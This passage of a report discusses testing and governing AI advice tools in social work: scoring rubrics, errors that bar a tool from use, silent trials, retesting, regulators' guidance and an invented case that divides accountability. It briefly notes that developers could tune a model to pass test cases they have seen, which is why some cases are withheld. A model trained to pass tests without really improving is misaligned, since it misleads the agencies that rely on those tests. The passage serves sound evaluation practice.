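| Services | Whether the service exists, has a place and accepts this client | A member of staff who telephones |
| Cultural fit | Whether people in the client's position would find the plan acceptable | Reviewers from several communities, including former clients |

Separate scores matter because a total can hide a weakness. The models in *K-Bench* had overall scores between 81 and 99, but their scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96. Most of that difference came from whether a model asked enough questions to understand the danger. *Same child, different risk*, an August 2026 study of childhood obesity, also reports that its combined score hid a failure common to all seven models.

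The agency also needs a list of errors that bar the tool from use, whatever its scores. It might include:

- proposing family mediation where someone may be facing a forced marriage
- leaving out violence that the file mentions
- telling a worker that she need not act on a suspicion of abuse when the law or her agency's procedures require it
- revealing confidential information to relatives without legal grounds

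In this invented result, the tool does well on 39 cases. For the frightened student, it suggests a warm, carefully planned meeting with her parents and an uncle whom they respect:

| Score (1–5) | Average of the other 39 cases | The student's case | Average of all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Law | 4.7 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Services | 4.2 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Cultural fit | 4.3 | 5 | 4.3 |
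| All four | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The plan that could get her killed leaves the overall average at 4.4 and lowers the law average by only 0.1, so separate scores alone would not have stopped the tool. The tool fails because the plan is on the list. The agency may then block it from advising on forced marriage or have the supplier correct it, but must rerun the whole test afterwards, since a correction can change other answers.

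A tool that passes the test may still be unsafe. If it made no barred errors in 40 cases drawn at random from the agency's work, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases with no barred errors. A small agency could share the work with neighbouring agencies, as long as each checks its own services.

### Recording the advice without acting on it

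A tool that passes should next go through a silent trial on new cases. The worker writes her own plan first. The model receives the same information, and the system stores the model's advice where she cannot see it. A supervisor not involved in the case reads the advice the same day, but only to check for signs of immediate danger. This check is needed because the agency could not defend ignoring a warning about violence that the worker had missed.

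After about three months, reviewers compare the two sets of plans without knowing who or what wrote each one. The agency also checks the model's forecasts against what happened, such as whether the home help started on time. A silent trial cannot show what would have happened if workers had followed the advice, or whether they would have noticed its mistakes. Workers may follow bad advice, as the radiologists did with false suggestions about mammograms, which is a reason to keep the first live use small and closely supervised.

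### Testing again after a change

The agency should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Jafari and colleagues found that their psychiatrists disagreed by different amounts, and about different qualities, depending on which model had written the replies, so a panel that agreed about the old model's replies may disagree about the new one's. The agency should also repeat the test when the instructions or settings change. *K-Bench* lists 125 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning setting, built from 33 models. Instructions to act as a therapist mostly helped the weaker models, and more reasoning did not help on average.

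When the law changes, testers need to write new cases as well as run the test again. Since 27 February 2023, it has been an offence in England and Wales to do anything intended to make a child marry before the age of 18, even without threats or pressure. Suppose a 17-year-old says she is happy to marry next month. Before the change, the right answer depended largely on whether she truly consented. Now the law treats the marriage as forced whatever she says, so testers using an answer key from 2022 would score the wrong advice as correct.

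Some test cases should be withheld from the supplier, because a developer who has seen them can tune a model to pass them without making it any better with new clients. Vowels and colleagues keep their test conversations private for this reason.

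## Professional rules and responsibility for decisions

A tool can pass an agency's tests and still give bad advice about the next client. Professional codes and care laws that long predate chatbots partly determine who is responsible for the resulting plan, and governments and regulators have recently added advice about AI.

### England's guidance of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, England's first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care. It is mainly for local authorities, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide care. There is a separate quick guide for practitioners.

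The guidance is non-statutory, so no Act obliges a council to follow it. That makes it weaker than the forced marriage guidance, which public bodies must take into account. But the government wants it to be the "single national reference point" for the sector, and if something went wrong, a council that had ignored it might struggle to explain why.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) lists the principles as governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Professional oversight could include checking cultural fit, provided the professional knows to look for it. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, welcomed the guidance for keeping practitioners' judgement central and added that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing and supporting the use of AI. This emphasis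 on organisations is a change from February, when Information for Practice carried the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers were fully accountable for their use of AI tools, despite a lack of training and guidance.

The sector had wanted clearer rules. In the summer, contributors to SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) raised consent, accuracy, bias and professional accountability, though avoiding AI was not their strongest message. In October, Lepone (2026) reported in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* that a charity wanted more support for care providers. The departments call their guidance a foundation and expect to add to it.

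The Equality Act 2010 already requires councils to consider how their work affects people of different races, sexes, ages and so on. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* expects public bodies to comply with the Act and to reduce bias in their models. However, even a careful check for bias doesn't show whether a tool's advice fits local circumstances. It might reveal that a tool assigned more unpaid care to daughters in South Asian families than to daughters in white ones, which would be an equality problem for the council. But it could miss a tool that sent every carer in the district to a respite service that closed last year, because that advice would treat all carers alike, even though it helped none of them.

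Care providers, such as home-care companies, also have instructions on checking what AI writes. The Department of Health and Social Care's guide *Using AI in adult social care* (September 2026) says care staff must review any AI-written care plan for accuracy. The department adds that there is little evidence so far that generative AI can write truly personalised plans. CQC, which regulates care providers in England, requires them in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* to keep monitoring and evaluating AI outputs and to tell people about the role of AI in their care. Ofsted, which inspects children's services, says its statement on AI is not its final position.

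Agencies choosing a tool can consult Research in Practice's *Developing ethical AI for social work*, which describes published guidance on the ethical challenges of procuring and deploying AI. They should also ask the supplier for error rates, but an overall rate is of little use unless the supplier can show which country's cases were used and who judged the answers.

### What regulators and associations expect of the worker

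The Ontario College of Social Workers and Social Service Workers (OCSWSSW) places more of the responsibility on the individual practitioner. In its *Practice Notes* (2026), published on 21 October, the college tells registrants that its standards apply whatever technology they use, and that identifying a tool's risks is their "sole responsibility". It does not recommend any tools. The notes are general guidance, but the college's standards are mandatory.

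Two of the standards come close to requiring evidence of fit, and OCSWSSW's earlier resource, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Practice*, quotes both. The first requires registrants to know the policies, legislation and services in their area of practice. The second requires them to support their recommendations with evidence and a credible body of professional knowledge. A Toronto worker who passed on California's 36-hour deadline for reporting abuse would fall short of the first, whatever her source. But both standards apply to the worker's recommendations, and neither requires anyone to test the tool on Ontario cases.

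The same resource makes good advice harder to get. It forbids registrants from entering client information into an AI tool, and its checklist includes leaving out client demographics. This is a sensible protection with a public chatbot. But a model that isn't given the exhausted carer's age, her father's language or what the neighbours might think can only rely on its defaults, so the worker has to do all the adapting herself. The college also expects clients to take part in setting their own goals and warns that AI-generated plans could affect their self-determination. Taking a draft to the carer and asking what she would change would help meet that standard and probably improve the fit.

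In the United States, state boards license social workers. The National Association of Social Workers (NASW) is a membership body whose advice on AI is not law. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a resource that NASW published in August, Galvan (2026) warns about bias and writes that AI models cannot assess the environmental and cultural contexts that clinical decisions need. This overstates the technology's limits, since models wrote more culturally aware replies once people had marked the phrases that mattered. It is still a sound working rule, because it leaves the judgement to someone who has met the family. But Galvan does not explain how a worker should make or record that judgement. She concludes that, without a national framework, clinicians must take responsibility for their own AI literacy.

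Social workers may face more rules on AI. According to NASW, the workgroup revising its Code of Ethics has recommended supplemental guidance on AI. NASW's *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* reports that state legislatures are also starting to act.

In spring 2025 Social Work England, the regulator of social workers in England, commissioned a literature review and an investigation into the use of AI. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, which summarises both, reports that it was not always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software's maker was accountable for what a tool produced. Many respondents nevertheless thought that social workers should be accountable for the accuracy of their records and for how they use AI. Of the social workers who had graduated in the past five years, 86% had received no specific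 teaching on AI in practice. The researchers recommended that the regulator consider updating its professional standards. The regulator endorsed the recommendation but has yet to decide how to respond.

The current standards already bind every registered social worker in England. Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, a London council's procedure for its staff, applies the standard on accountability for one's practice to the use of AI. Detailed official rules on AI could weaken social workers' sense of accountability, because a worker who has ticked every box on a list may feel that the decision is no longer hers. But some rules, such as a requirement to look up the law before acting on a model's account of it, leave the decision to her.

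### Māori authority over data and services

New Zealand's rules on fitting social work to the country draw on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the treaty that Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. To ensure that social workers are competent and accountable, the *Social Workers Registration Act 2003* provides for the Social Workers Registration Board, which registers them, and a tribunal that can discipline them. The board's *Hōkaitanga o ngā Mahi* describes social work practice as based on Te Tiriti and using both Indigenous and social work theories.

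This description covers a plan from a model as much as any other, although the board did not write it with AI in mind. If a worker adopted a plan for a Māori elder that included no questions about the wider family, she could not defend it just by showing that it followed a textbook. The AI screening that the Social Workers Registration Board's *Onboard newsletter* (2025) announced is a separate matter, since it checks registration applications for AI-written text.

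In *AI and Digital Technologies*, the New Zealand Human Rights Commission argues that Te Tiriti and existing human rights law already provide a framework for governing AI, and that under it Māori must have meaningful influence over how AI systems are governed and used. The commission also treats Māori data sovereignty (the authority of Māori over data about them) as a foundation of any national approach. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports on a framework for such data by Te Kāhui Raraunga, which works for a group of iwi (tribal) leaders. The group is urging government agencies to adopt the framework, so it does not bind them yet.

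Ontario's standards also list Indigenous worldviews and ways of knowing among the kinds of evidence a worker may use, but she still chooses the tool and decides what to make of its answer. The New Zealand commission's position, by contrast, is about who controls the system. An agency there might get a client's consent to put her notes into a tool and still need to settle with Māori whether the tool should hold such notes at all. Māori reviewers who only score a tool's answers also have much less influence than reviewers who can refuse the tool.

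| Source | Binding? | What it asks about fit |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Education, guidance | No | The announced principles include professional oversight |
| UK government, ethics framework | The equality duties it cites are law | Care about bias and discrimination |
| OCSWSSW, standards | Yes, on registrants | Knowledge of local law, policy and services, and evidence for recommendations |
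| Galvan, for NASW | No | Workers should not expect AI to assess cultural context |
| Social Workers Registration Board, description of practice | The Act behind it is law | Practice based on Te Tiriti, with Indigenous theories |
| New Zealand Human Rights Commission | No, though it relies on existing law | Māori influence over how systems are governed and used |

### One bad plan and the people who could have stopped it

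Suppose the exhausted carer lives in England. A newly qualified council worker asks the council's tool how to get the brothers to help more. The tool recommends a family meeting to divide up the night-time care, then a formal assessment of the daughter's own needs if the family has not managed after six weeks.

Section 10 of the Care Act 2014 requires the council to assess a carer who appears to need support. The council cannot make the daughter's assessment depend on whether her brothers help, even though plenty of social work theory supports trying the family first. The assessment must also cover whether she is willing to go on caring. The worker follows the plan, and in the fifth week the daughter collapses and her father goes into a care home at a day's notice.

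The company that developed the underlying model never saw the case and had little reason to test the model on English carers' rights, but the supplier that turned it into a social care product should have done so. Testing the product with a dozen invented carers would probably have exposed the fault. Both companies are accountable mainly through their contracts. Social Work England registers individual social workers and cannot discipline a software company, so the council's best chance of holding the supplier to account is a contract that requires it to test the product against English law and correct errors promptly.

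The council could have run those tests itself before giving the tool to staff. Afterwards, only the council could have seen a pattern across cases. One late assessment looks like an ordinary backlog, but a manager might notice if far fewer carers were getting assessments since the tool arrived. The council is also legally responsible, because the Care Act gives the duty to the local authority and buying a tool does not transfer it. The daughter can complain to the council and then to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman.

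The supervisor read "family meeting held, review in six weeks", which looked like good practice. She could have caught the error only by noticing that an assessment was missing. She answers to the council for how well she supervises and, if she is a registered social worker, to the regulator too.

The worker had the best evidence that six weeks was too long, because she had sat with the daughter. She may not have known section 10 well enough to see that the plan broke it. She is still accountable under her professional standards, and using the tool does not excuse her. The daughter might have objected to the delay herself if anyone had told her she had a right to an assessment.

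Ontario's "sole responsibility" has one advantage here, because the client can always find a named person who answers for the decision. But it is unfair to hold the worker solely responsible, because she cannot measure a tool's error rate from her own caseload and may never see the supplier's tests. It is more reasonable to hold her responsible for what she could have checked, which is the law on carers and the state the daughter was in, and to hold the council responsible for choosing and testing the tool. Trowler's statement about organisations is consistent with this.

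This division depends on the council knowing which tools its staff use. In Social Work England's research, 24% of the social workers had used generative AI without direction from their employer. If the carer's worker had asked a public chatbot privately, nobody at the council could have tested it, and more of the blame would fall on her. The council would still have to explain why she had no approved tool and say whether it had given her any instructions about using other tools.

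### What a supervisor needs to see

Human review works badly when the reviewer sees only the finished plan, because the mismatch may come from how the plan was made. In the carer's case, the worker asked how to get the brothers to help more. A supervisor who read that question would see that the worker had settled on the family as the solution before the tool gave any advice. She could also see whether the worker had mentioned England to the tool or left out something important that was in the file, such as the shouting.

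The supervisor also needs the tool's sources and their dates. If the plan is based on two articles about family therapy and cites no English law, she knows nobody has checked its legal side. If the tool gives no sources, somebody has to look up the law before the worker acts.

Assumptions are harder to see. The carer's plan works only if the brothers can take some of the nights, the daughter is willing to continue, and both she and her father are safe for six weeks. An agency can tell a model to list its assumptions, much as the Shanghai workflow marks unknown facts, but the model generates that list the same way it generates the plan and may omit one that matters. The supervisor should therefore also ask the worker what would have to be true of this family for the plan to work, and how she knows that it is true.

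The worker should also give her own view of the case before the supervisor reads the plan. But a supervisor with the same training may still share her blind spots. A colleague from the family's community may be a better judge of what the father or the neighbours would find acceptable, and the daughter may be better still.

If an agency keeps the question, the model's original answer and the worker's changes on file, a later reviewer can trace an error. The agency then stores more about the family, so it has to decide who can read the record and for how long. Ontario's standards forbid workers to sign a document that they know, or ought to know, is misleading. A worker who signs an AI-written plan presents it as her professional judgement, so she has her own reason to keep track of what she changed.

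### Whether review uses up the time saved

Agencies usually buy these tools to save time, and for paperwork the tools can still save time even with this checking. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, a pilot in Swindon cut the average time for writing up a Care Act assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. If a supervisor spent half an hour reading the result, the council would still save two hours per assessment.

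Checking a tool's advice can take longer than the tool saves. Staff at Peterborough's council built an assistant called Hey Geraldine from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or roughly 300 hours. If each check took 20 minutes, checking every answer would take about 400 hours. Checking one in four would take about 100 hours and leave a net saving of about 200. Basing an assistant on a local expert's knowledge should help its advice fit local conditions, but Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* describes the cost of customised tools as prohibitive for many care providers.

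The agency then has to decide which answers to check. In Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, Luke Geoghegan of the British Association of Social Workers recommends scrutiny "proportionate to the task", with more for complicated recommendations. But complexity is an imperfect guide, since the carer's plan was simple and looked routine. It would be safer to choose answers by their possible consequences. A supervisor could fully review any answer that delays or refuses a service, applies a legal rule, involves contacting relatives or concerns someone's safety, and the worker could check the rest. The carer's plan would have gone to the supervisor because it delayed an assessment and involved her brothers.

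The Swindon pilot also cut the average assessment conversation from an hour and a half to 30 minutes, which the government presents as time saved. Some of that hour may have been note-taking, which is no loss. But if part of it was listening, the worker may have missed things a carer would have mentioned, such as that her brothers had not visited since the stroke. A supervisor could not learn these details by reading the plan.
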